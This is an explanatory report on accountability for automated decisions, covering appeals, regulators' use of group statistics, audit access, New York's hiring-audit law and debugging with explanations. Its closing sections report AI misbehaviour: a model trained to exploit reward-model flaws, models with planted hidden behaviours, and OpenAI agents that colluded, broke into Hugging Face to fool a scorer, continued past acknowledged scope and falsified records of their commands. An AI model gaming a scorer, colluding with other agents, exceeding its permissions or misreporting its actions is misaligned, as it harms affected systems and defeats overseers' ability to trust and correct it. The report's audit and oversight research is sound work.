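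Bad complaints are unlikely to explain the whole change, and Experian probably also changed how it handled complaints. If it had kept granting the same number, total complaints would have had to grow about twentyfold in a year for its rate to fall from 20 per cent to 1 per cent.

### Appeals over health care and loans

American health insurers often require patients to get approval before treatment. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* covers private plans in Medicare, the public programme mainly for older people. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) adds 2025 figures from the largest insurers, including figures for plans in Medicaid, which serves people on low incomes, and for plans bought on public marketplaces. Insurers increasingly use AI in these decisions,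 but the figures don't separate automated decisions from human ones.

British banks set up a formal appeals process for businesses they had refused loans. City AM's *Banks deemed open to lending* gives results from the process's early years.

| Decisions | Share of refusals appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7%, at least in part |
| Medicare Advantage, 2025 | Not given | 67% |
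| Medicaid managed care, 2025 | Not given | 47% |
| Marketplace plans, 2025 | Not given | 43% |
| British small-business loans | 2% | 40% obtained some credit |

Out of every 1,000 Medicare Advantage refusals in 2024, patients or their doctors appealed 115 and won about 93. If a quarter of the other 885 would have been overturned on appeal, that is 221 refusals, more than twice as many as were won. The real share is unknown and can't be inferred from the appeals that were made, because people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal. Some successful appeals may also have supplied a missing document, so the insurer's first decision could have been reasonable given the information it had.

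A business that was refused a loan and never appealed still went without the loan, and it may not have known that it could appeal. City AM presented the low number of appeals as evidence that banks were willing to lend, but that number doesn't include these businesses.

If a Medicare Advantage plan rejects an appeal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, which doesn't happen in the other two markets. According to KFF, government inspectors have suggested that this gives the plans a reason to check appeals more carefully. The higher success rate of Medicare Advantage appeals fits that suggestion, though patients and treatments also differ between the markets.

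None of these figures show how many people first asked for an explanation, or whether getting one helped them win. Hiring probably produces far fewer appeals, since American employers generally don't have to tell applicants why they were rejected. British lenders at least look for some of the relevant evidence when they review an appeal. Lombard's *Appeal a decision* promises that a separate team will check whether the lender correctly considered the appropriate information, which could catch wrong data and some overlooked evidence.

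### Acting together

In interviews with Schmude and colleagues, experts distinguished individual from collective challenges, and challenges in court from those made through other channels. The experts discussed a French algorithm that flags welfare claimants for possible fraud. One claimant might show that her own file is wrong, while a group might show that the system keeps making the same mistake.

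Platform workers could challenge decisions by pooling their data. Suppose a ride-hailing company suspends 60 of its 400 drivers for "irregular trips" and sends each an accurate list of his unusual routes. One driver replies that roadworks near the airport forced him to make detours. The company cannot tell how much this matters. The drivers then request and combine their records. Of the 50 who worked near the airport, the company suspended 45, compared with 15 of the other 350. These figures support the driver's explanation, and the company can check them against its own.

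Contesting a decision is easier when many people do it, but recourse can become harder. If a thousand applicants follow the same advice to change something that only signals reliability, it stops distinguishing reliable applicants and the advice no longer works. A company will find it harder to deny an error that a thousand people have documented, but it may dismiss their complaints as copied from a template because they look alike, even though a repeated error produces similar complaints.

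Public authorities can act for people who would struggle to organise. In a 2015 settlement with 32 state attorneys general, the credit bureaus agreed to improve how they handled disputes, identity theft and files that mix up two people's records. The settlement doesn't seem to have been enough. In 2026 the National Consumer Law Center still described all three as problems and urged the states to consider similar action again.

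## Whether regulators can assess a system from this information

A regulator has to judge how a system treats everyone, including the people it approves and the people who never complain. Explanations of individual refusals are poor evidence of this, even when they are all true.

Suppose a lender approves applicants with at least $4,000 in their accounts and refuses everyone else. It truthfully tells each refused applicant that the reason was a low balance. In one year it receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups:

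| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 600 | 420 |
| Refused, with the reason "low balance" | 400 | 580 |
| Approval rate | 60% | 42% |

Group B's approval rate is 70% of group A's (0.42 ÷ 0.60), which is below the four-fifths (80%) benchmark in US employment law. The benchmark doesn't bind lenders, but a gap this size would give a regulator reason to look further.

Nobody could find the gap from one refusal letter, or even from all 980. Group B received 580 of them, but if 1,450 people from group B had applied, its refusal rate would have been 40 per cent, the same as group A's. The regulator needs to know how many people from each group applied, and refusal letters don't contain that number. More detailed letters wouldn't help, even if they were correct, because a counterfactual would only give each person the balance she needed, and an attribution would only show that her balance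 lowered her score.

Changing an applicant's group and rerunning the model would reveal nothing either, because the lender's rule doesn't use the group. The gap exists because people in group B tend to have less in their accounts.

A ratio of 0.70 does not prove unlawful discrimination. If the lender had received only 20 applications from each group and approved 12 and 8, the ratio would be 0.67, but chance could easily explain the difference. With 1,000 in each group, chance is very unlikely to explain it. The regulator must then ask whether the lender needs the rule. Suppose a lower balance requirement, combined with a check for missed payments, would lead to the same number of defaults and approve 58 per cent of group A and 50 per cent of group B. The ratio would rise to 0.86, and the lender would have to justify keeping its old rule. To find this alternative, the regulator would need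 applicants' records and repayment histories, which no lender could publish.

### Technical documentation and logs

Annex IV of the EU's AI Act lists the technical documentation that the provider of a high-risk system must prepare before selling it. The table shows how some of the annex's main items apply to the invented lender, assuming the lender bought its model from a provider.

| Annex IV item | What a regulator could check |
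|---|---|
| Intended purpose, version and interaction with other software | Whether the lender uses the model for the purpose it was built for |
| General logic, main design choices and what the system optimises | Why the balance counts for so much |
| Origin, selection and labelling of the training data | Whether the data included borrowers with low balances who repaid |
| Test methods and metrics, including for potentially discriminatory impacts, with dated and signed reports | Whether the provider knew about the gap before it sold the model |
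| Expected accuracy for particular groups, and foreseeable unintended outcomes | Whether the provider warned the lender |
| Changes over the system's lifetime, and the plan for monitoring it after sale | Whether anyone kept checking |

The signed test reports are especially useful because a regulator can compare what a provider knew with what it told its customers. But the provider writes all of this information, and for credit scoring the Act lets it assess its own compliance without an outside body. A regulator may so first see the file after something has gone wrong. The file also can't contain the lender's actual approval rates, which depend on who applies and where the lender sets its pass mark.

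High-risk systems must also keep logs automatically, and providers and deployers generally have to store them for at least six months. Authorities can demand full access to the documentation and to the training and test data. They can demand source code only if they need it to assess compliance and other checks have proved insufficient. Most of these duties won't apply to credit and hiring systems until December 2027, so there is no record yet of how well regulators use the resulting information.

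### How much access an audit needs

An auditor with black-box access can only send a system inputs and record the outputs, as an ordinary user can. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that this is too little. They want auditors to also have white-box access, which lets them examine a model's weights and internal calculations and train it further, and "outside-the-box" access, which covers documentation, code, data and the results of the developer's own tests.

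They argue, in part, that an auditor who can only send queries has to guess where the failures are. If a model mishandles one application in 100,000, an auditor who tries 10,000 random applications has about a 90 per cent chance of missing the problem. With white-box access, she can use the model's internal calculations to search for inputs that make it fail. Further training can also bring out dangerous abilities that a developer has suppressed but not removed. An auditor who knows how the developer trained and tested the model can look for weaknesses that those tests were likely to miss.

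Developers worry that such access would make models easier to steal. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors under legal duties of confidentiality could run their tests through a restricted interface or at a secure site, without taking a copy of the model.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit requires at least black-box access. Querying provides evidence about the particular system under audit, works for any type of model, and shows how the system would really behave. An auditor who has only documents can't be sure that the system matches them. Black-box access can be the minimum for every audit and still be too little for a rigorous one, so the two positions are compatible. Neither kind of model access would be enough to audit the invented lender, though. The gap comes from both the rule and the applicants' balances, so the auditor would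 also need the applicants' data.

Some companies have since given more access voluntarily. In October 2026 Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, the non-profit evaluator. The company had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators. Companies that give access voluntarily can usually set its terms, and those terms mattered in METR's case.

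### New York City's hiring law

New York City tried to make hiring software accountable mainly through publication. Under Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, an employer that uses an automated tool to choose candidates for jobs or promotions must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and tell candidates about the tool. Auditors calculate each group's impact ratio, which is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. The same calculation produced 0.70 for the invented lender, so the law requires the right kind of figure.

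Few employers published an audit. Shortly after the law took effect, Fleischer-Black could find only five companies' results, even with tips from lawyers and auditors (*NYC AI Audit Law*). Wright, Muenster and colleagues ran a larger study, *Null Compliance* (2024), in which student investigators checked 391 employers. They found that 18 had posted audits and 13 had posted notices for candidates.

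The study's title refers to the difficulty of interpreting the other employers' silence. The law applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An outsider can't tell whether a silent employer uses no such tool, has decided its tool doesn't count, or is breaking the law.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, had the same difficulty. Thomas DiNapoli, the New York State Comptroller, published an audit of its work in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that he found enforcement "ineffective", partly because the department handled complaints badly. A summary of the audit reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025) adds that the department had particular trouble when employers had not disclosed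 their use of AI or posted an audit. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the department found one problem among 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found 17 possible violations among the same 32. Employers' secrecy can't explain that difference, so the department also needed to check more carefully.

New York City has promised to improve its enforcement of Local Law 144, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes a much tougher approach since a new mayor took office in January 2026, but the department's early targets were hidden fees and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how automated employment tools affect employees,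 which may at least show how widespread the tools are.

Even a published audit can mislead. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, identify problems with the reliability of the data and with impact ratios themselves. (They work for a company that sells auditing software.) One way a ratio can mislead follows from the city's rules, which let auditors combine data from several employers using the same tool:

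| | Men selected | Women selected | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer 1 | 500 of 1,000 | 300 of 1,000 | 0.60 |
| Employer 2 | 300 of 1,000 | 400 of 1,000 | 1.00 |
| Combined | 800 of 2,000 | 700 of 2,000 | 0.875 |

The first employer could publish the combined ratio of 0.875 and appear to pass the four-fifths test. A regulator would need the separate figures to notice the problem. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that published 0.60 would comply with it but would give rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination lawsuit. That gives employers with bad results a reason to decide that the law doesn't cover their tools.

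Self-reporting is also a problem inside the city government. In August, City & State (2026) reported on another state audit, which drew attention to the city's reliance on agencies to report their own AI tools. A city spokesperson replied that the latest annual list contained a record number of tools. That is progress, but the number of tools listed doesn't show how many are missing.

### The Apple Card inquiry

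New York State's Apple Card inquiry shows what a regulator can do with data on a whole population. In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that his Apple Card credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they shared their finances. Other couples reported similar differences. The state's Department of Financial Services investigated Goldman Sachs, the card's issuer.

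The department's *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) describes an analysis of data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants. Investigators also examined the bank's records and interviewed people who had complained. They found no evidence of unlawful discrimination against women, and concluded that men and women with similar credit histories generally received similar results. Couples who share their money can have very different credit histories, for example if one has only ever been an authorized user on the other's card.

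Couples' complaints alone could not have settled this, because couples with equal limits had no reason to complain. But they did start the inquiry, and the department criticised the bank for poor transparency and customer service. Better explanations might have answered some couples' questions without an investigation.

Regulators still have to analyse population data correctly. If a regulator compared only the invented lender's applicants who had the same balance, it would find no difference between the groups, since the lender approves everyone with at least $4,000 and refuses everyone with less. Comparing similar applicants tests whether a lender applies its criteria equally, but a regulator also has to examine whether those criteria are justified. Members of the public can't repeat an analysis of confidential applications, so they depend on the regulator to explain which comparisons it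 made.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Regulators of the most advanced AI models have a harder task because much of the relevant information concerns unreleased models. METR's work with Anthropic in 2026 shows that access can make a large difference and that little of the resulting evidence may reach the public.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risk that AI would automate AI research. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a survey whose sample size and wording made it weak evidence about the overall risk. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published for METR in October, was a lighter review based only on the internal version of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted this review but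 did neither.

METR had much better access for its next assessment, which examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that, between August and late October, Anthropic provided test scores for unreleased models, internal training measurements and time with its researchers, and that METR neither asked for nor received access to the models themselves. This was close to the reverse of a black-box audit, with plenty of inside information and no queries. This access suited a question about the pace of research but wouldn't suit one about how a model behaves.

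METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said that 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate would not have been surprising. It also judged that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration.

The private risk report also differed in wording from the public version. According to Brinsa, the public version described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of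 catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers would have understood the situation better if they had seen the estimate, although the public wording was not false.

Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR kept control of its conclusions and had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether the redactions mattered. It published a table describing the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

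Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible. If a company has found ways to speed up dangerous research, publishing them could increase the risk the assessment was meant to measure. But the redactions also protect the company's commercial lead, and an outsider can't tell how many of them were necessary for safety.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argued in September that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, thinks the science of these risks is too young for evaluators to merely verify companies' claims. Other scientists need the evidence to form their own views, and other companies need enough detail to copy methods that work. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, nobody can tell whether it investigated well, and companies can hire evaluators likely to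 be friendly. Cotra accepts that trade secrets and limited time make full publication impossible.

On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, then asked Anthropic for the unredacted assessment. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf on 4 December, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied the same day. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material, but pointed out that Anthropic could still share it with the committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

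Byrne's distinction is important because White's stated concern, that the information could accelerate other developers, is mainly an objection to publication. Sharing the information with a committee carries much less of that risk, though a committee could leak it. In Bovens's terms, neither METR nor the committee was a complete forum, because METR could question Anthropic but could not impose consequences, while the committee could at least press for legislation but could not see the evidence.

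### Late notice and compulsory demands

A regulator can't ask for evidence about an incident it hasn't heard of. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a portal for data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the government didn't learn of the breach until September. The prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

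A three-month delay can do harm even when the effects are minor. Investigators may lose logs in that time, and a government can't warn other agencies about a weakness it doesn't know about. The 72-hour reporting rules in New York and Illinois won't solve this, because developers will report to authorities in those states, not to a foreign government whose portal an agent has entered. A useful rule would also require developers to notify whoever runs the affected system.

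After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the chair of the UK House of Commons science committee wrote to the minister for AI to ask what reporting requirements existed for such incidents and whether he thought them adequate (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). The EU's amended AI Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines serious incidents to include breaches of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, as well as physical harm. Unlawful discrimination by a credit model could therefore count, although someone would first have to calculate the approval rates to detect it.

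Some regulators can compel companies to provide evidence without an AI-specific law. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 for documents about incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that the FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and from people at other AI companies.

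Testimony can fill gaps in documents. An executive can explain who knew about a failed test and why the company released the model anyway, information that may not appear in any system card. The FTC can also compare what a company told the public with what its staff told one another, and a serious discrepancy could itself be deceptive. But the FTC has to suspect something before it knows what to ask for, and it has not yet published findings showing how well its demands worked.

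Illinois will take a more routine approach, with annual audits of large frontier developers starting in 2028. The audits' usefulness will depend largely on whether auditors can examine models and question staff or have to work mainly from documents the developer selects. METR's experience suggests that each published audit should describe what the auditors saw, what the developer refused to provide and how far the audit's conclusions depend on redacted evidence.

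### When the deployer lacks the evidence

The organisation that owes someone an explanation often doesn't hold the evidence for it. Piernot, in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, describes decisions as chains that can run through a deployer, a software provider, a cloud company and the developer of the underlying model. The deployer may log the system's inputs and outputs but have no record of the model version, the instructions given to the model, the documents the system retrieved or the thresholds that turned its output into a decision.

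Suppose an employer rejects a candidate in August because a rented screening tool gave her 61 points when she needed 70. She complains, and in October a regulator asks the employer to reproduce the result. The tool now gives the same CV 74 points. The provider may have updated its model, someone may have changed the instructions, or the model may give different scores on different runs. Without a record of the August version, the regulator can't tell which, and any explanation the employer generates in October will describe a system that would have accepted her.

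Contracts could fix much of this by requiring the provider to record each version and keep old ones available for testing. But a small employer renting software from a large company may have little power to negotiate. This imbalance was a central concern of *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights. After an inquiry lasting more than a year, the committee found that powerful developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to deployers, who are often less able to identify risks or prevent harm. It also found that people often don't know AI is affecting them, and described the law as "patchy and confused".

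The committee called for an AI Bill that would place responsibility on whoever is best able to prevent harm. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the committee's 20 recommendations include due diligence duties for both developers and deployers. The committee also wants a single AI regulator. *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (Computer Weekly, 2026) counts at least 13 British regulators with AI responsibilities, none of them dedicated to AI.

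A single regulator could follow a decision along the whole chain, whereas an employment regulator might stop at the employer. But existing regulators told the committee that legal powers are not enough without money and closer cooperation. New York City's experience supports them. Its department had a law to enforce and 32 companies to examine, but still missed most of the possible violations.

### What to publish and what to share in confidence

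Some facts are useful only if they are public. A job applicant won't complain about a tool she has never heard of, and a regulator can't know in advance which journalist will notice a suspicious figure. Publication also allows the public to check the regulator. Regulators need other facts to test a system, but publishing them would expose people's private records, help thieves or reveal a provider's methods. The table divides the evidence into these two groups.

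| Subject | Publish | Share in confidence with a regulator or auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Use | That an organisation uses the system, for what decisions, and who supplies it | Contracts, instructions to the model and exact thresholds |
| Treatment of groups | Applications and approvals for each group, separately for each deployer | Individual applications and later outcomes |
| Testing | Methods, main results and known limits | Unpublished test questions, raw results and signed internal reports |
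| The model | Dates of significant changes | Weights, source code, training data and old versions |
| Incidents | What happened, whom it affected, and when the company told the authorities | Logs and details that could help someone repeat an attack |
| Outside assessments | Conclusions, the assessors' access, and a description of every important redaction | The redacted evidence |

A regulator should be able to see both columns, and it could use the published figures to decide where to look first. Publishing group figures requires some care, because a table showing that a small employer rejected its only applicant from some group would identify that person. Combining several years' results would usually prevent this.

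Deciding who should see evidence like METR's is hardest, because outside scientists need it to check the conclusions, but rival developers could use it to move faster. Its value to rivals should fall with time, so a company could give it to a second group of reviewers immediately and publish it a year or two later. The field moves so quickly that publication would come too late to influence the decisions the evidence was about, but readers could still check whether the evaluators had judged it well.

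## Whether developers can find faults

Unlike applicants and most auditors, developers can rerun a model thousands of times, read its training data and examine its internal calculations. But they still need some idea of what to look for, and explanations have proved better at confirming suspected faults than at revealing unsuspected ones.

### The debugging loop

Debugging a model means tracing its errors to a cause in its design, data or training. Suppose a bank replaces its scoring formula with a complex model that also considers how long applicants have held their jobs. The model rejects a self-employed plumber with twelve years in business and healthy finances. The table shows how the bank's engineers might find and fix the fault.

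| Step | What the engineers do | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Odd output | They hear from a loan officer that the refusal looks wrong | A complaint, or error figures for groups of applicants |
| Hypothesis | They see that "years in job" lowered his score most, and guess that the software reads his blank employer field as zero years | An explanation of his case, and documentation of the data |
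| Test | They enter twelve years and rerun the model, then do the same for 500 other self-employed applicants | The ability to change inputs |
| Repair | They add a question about years in business to the form and retrain the model | Control of the form and the model |
| Check | They compare decisions before and after the repair for everyone with a blank field | Results for many cases, including new ones |

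The explanation of the plumber's case is most useful for forming the hypothesis, because it saves the engineers from checking every feature. It doesn't show how many other people the fault affects, and it is a poor test of whether the repair works. If the engineers replaced every blank with twelve years, the plumber would get his loan, but so might unemployed applicants, because the model would treat them as having steady jobs.

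Aggregate testing can also alert developers to faults. *Explainability-aided Domain Generalization for Image Classification* (2021) describes tools that display a model's error statistics and tools that use "model assertions", automatic checks for outputs that are probably wrong. A bank could use an assertion to flag every case in which a higher income lowers the score. Engineers would then find such cases without waiting for a customer to complain, but only if they had thought of the rule beforehand.

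### Pneumonia and horses

The pneumonia case is one of the best-known examples of developers finding a fault by reading a model. In the 1990s, researchers trained several kinds of model on the same patient records. The neural networks were the most accurate, but the researchers noticed the problem with asthma in a different model, which consisted of readable rules. The neural networks had probably picked up the same pattern, since they were trained on the same data.

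The researchers could have corrected the networks for asthma, but they worried about similar patterns that no rule had revealed. Caruana and colleagues later built more accurate readable models, in which a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, perhaps because such patients get care quickly. Doctors recognised these effects as dangerous because they already knew how hospitals treat such patients. An engineer without that knowledge might have mistaken the asthma rule for a real medical finding.

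Image classifiers can't be read this way, so Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, used heat maps of the pixels that contributed to each answer. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to understand human language but was reading questioners' faces, as *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two classifiers that recognised horses very accurately. The neural network's heat maps highlighted the horse and rider, while those of the other classifier, an older type, highlighted the lower left corner of the picture, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming their source.

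The researchers then tested the hypothesis. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures greatly weakened the older classifier's answer but hardly affected the neural network's. Adding the tag to a picture of a Ferrari made the older classifier call it a horse. These tests are stronger evidence than the heat maps because they show how adding or removing the tag changes the answer. Accuracy figures hadn't revealed the fault because the test pictures had the same tags as the training pictures.

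Someone still had to look at the right heat maps. To reduce that work, Lapuschkin and colleagues developed software that groups similar heat maps across a whole dataset. It sorted the horse pictures into four groups, and in two of them the classifier had relied on the tag. It also revealed a fault in the neural network that people had missed when inspecting its heat maps by hand. The network was recognising aeroplanes partly by the plain blue borders that the researchers had added to make the pictures square. This second fault is good evidence for combining explanations, because the pattern became visible only when the software compared heat maps from many pictures.

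### Tests with planted faults

Successes like these don't show how often explanations fail to reveal a fault, because undetected faults go unreported. Researchers can measure this by planting faults themselves. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted several kinds of fault in image classifiers and checked whether feature attributions changed in a useful way.

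In one test, researchers put every bird in the training pictures against a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The resulting model could sort empty skies from empty forests with 97 per cent accuracy, so it had learned the backgrounds, and the attributions highlighted them too. In another test, they gave 10 per cent of the training pictures the wrong label. The attributions for a picture looked much the same whether its label was right or wrong. This makes sense, since a model can base its output on the dog in the picture and still have learned to label it a bird.

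They also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling software that identifies dog breeds. The testers saw pictures, the model's answers and heat maps, then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model. They firmly rejected models with wrong labels or damaged weights, but mostly because the answers were wrong. They were less sure about the model that relied on backgrounds, although most noticed that its heat maps highlighted unexpected parts of the picture. People who know less about the subject than these testers knew about dogs might rely more on the heat maps, because they would find it harder to spot wrong answers.

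In these tests the researchers knew which fault they had planted and could check for it. Two years later Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, examined the harder case in which the user doesn't know what the fault is. They trained models on X-rays of hands and knees and on pictures of dogs, adding a misleading signal (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to one category.

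To confirm that a model relied on the signal, they added it to pictures the model had placed in other categories and measured

spurious score = share of those pictures that the model now moves to the category with the signal

A model counted as faulty if its score was above 0.85 and as sound if its score was below 0.1 for every signal and category. A developer could run the same test on a real model in minutes, but would first have to suspect the tag.

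When the researchers applied feature attributions to X-rays with a tag, the faulty models' heat maps highlighted the tag. The sound models' heat maps also highlighted it to some extent, which could lead a developer to look for a fault that didn't exist. On X-rays without a tag, the faulty models' heat maps showed little sign of a fault. The methods were also poor at revealing reliance on the blurred background, even when the researchers tested for it directly.

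The 2022 paper included a study of 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Only some were told about possible misleading signals. The table gives the median rating in each condition, where 5 means "definitely recommend".

| What participants saw | Sound model, not told | Faulty model, not told | Sound model, told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
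| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The only people who rejected the faulty model were those who saw concept scores and had been told what to look for. These scores measure how far the output depends on a concept the user defined in advance, such as "hospital tag". Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods worked when the fault was unknown. That is slightly harsh, since heat maps and concept scores lowered the faulty model's median rating from 4 to 3 even among people who hadn't been told. That much doubt might prompt a careful developer to run more tests, but it would not be enough to keep the model off the market.

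*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanations may reveal unknown faults, and proposes a different way to measure whether they can. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021), which the credit bureau SCHUFA partly funded, warns that results from such tests might not apply to real debugging. A developer who works on one model for a year has more chances to notice something odd than a volunteer who sees a few pictures, but the volunteers had the advantage of knowing that their job was to judge whether the model was reliable.

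### A planted objective

A fault in a language model can be harder to see than a tag in the corner of a picture. In 2025 Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, getting high scores from reward models, the software that scores a model's answers during training. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The researchers had given the model invented documents describing flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of these flaws. The model also exploited flaws that it had only read about in the documents, which suggests that it had learned a general aim as well as specific habits.

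Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three identified the objective within the three days allowed. They searched the data, tried to provoke revealing answers and examined the model's internal calculations. The fourth team could only send the model questions, as a customer would, and failed. Four teams are too few to measure how much each kind of access helped. But the training data contained the documents that had taught the model about the flaws, so a team that searched the data could find the cause of the model's behaviour as well as observe it.

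Anthropic later gave the same task to automated auditors, AI agents that question a model and use analysis tools on it. A single agent found the objective in 13 per cent of its attempts. When another agent combined the findings of many attempts, the success rate rose to 42 per cent. Software can easily repeat an investigation, but somebody has to recognise the right answer among the results. If each attempt independently has a 13 per cent chance of success, ten attempts will include at least one success about 75 per cent of the time, usually alongside eight or nine wrong theories.

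AuditBench, a 2026 successor, extends the exercise to 56 language models with planted behaviours of 14 kinds, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty. The models don't disclose these behaviours when asked. The automated auditor did best with tools that generated many varied questions, and some tools that worked well on their own didn't help the auditor. In 2025, the team that could only ask questions failed, but its task was different. Asking enough questions can expose a habit of flattery, whereas the 2025 teams also had to work out why a model kept adding chocolate to recipes.

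These exercises are easier than real debugging because the auditors know, or can reasonably guess, that someone has planted a fault. A company checking a new model doesn't know whether there is anything to find, and if its auditors find nothing, it can't tell whether the model is sound or the audit was weak. Testing the same auditors on models with planted faults gives the company some idea of how often they miss one.

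### Why agents attacked Hugging Face

Investigators had a real fault to diagnose after the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could break into software. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports what two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, learned in six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged.

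METR found that many of the agents were trying to learn how an automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. These agents had received tasks that were impossible to solve in the required way, and they soon worked out how to produce the right answers by cheating. But they expected the scorer to read their records and reject answers obtained improperly. The technology news site The Decoder, citing OpenAI, gave a simpler explanation in July, reporting that the agents wanted to steal the test's answers.

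METR used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The AI classified 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as seeking solutions or records of earlier attempts. An agent could have both motives. The main motive was the scorer for about 60 per cent and solutions or records for about 30 per cent. METR didn't have time to check these classifications carefully.

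Written reasoning can leave out what determined a decision, so the agents' actions are useful supporting evidence. Many agents kept working for days after they had the right answer, which they had no reason to do if the right answer was all they wanted. This fits their reasoning about the scorer. They believed the test would check how they had obtained their answers, but OpenAI's version didn't. They stated this belief both in their reasoning and in their messages to one another. A log of their other actions would have shown only that they ignored answers that would have earned full marks.

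The agents' reasoning also helps rule out a misunderstanding of the task. Agents often wrote that their actions were outside its scope. One justified continuing with "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." If the agents had mistaken the attack for part of the test, clearer instructions might have prevented it. But they had already identified it as out of scope, so OpenAI had to change how its models behave when a task can't be done.

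The evidence had several weaknesses. In about 7 per cent of the records, agents had falsified the account of what some of their commands did. The cases METR found were small and obvious experiments, but better forgeries would have been harder to notice. The records were also too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a public OpenAI model. These agents made mistakes and tended to accept the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack had run on the same model.

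METR couldn't query the model behind the other 95 per cent or so because OpenAI had blocked access to it. METR therefore couldn't test a hypothesis in the most direct way, by repeating the situation with one thing changed. It could read that an agent had continued because its task was impossible, but it couldn't give the same agent a possible task to see whether it stayed within the rules. The agreed scope of the investigation also excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training.

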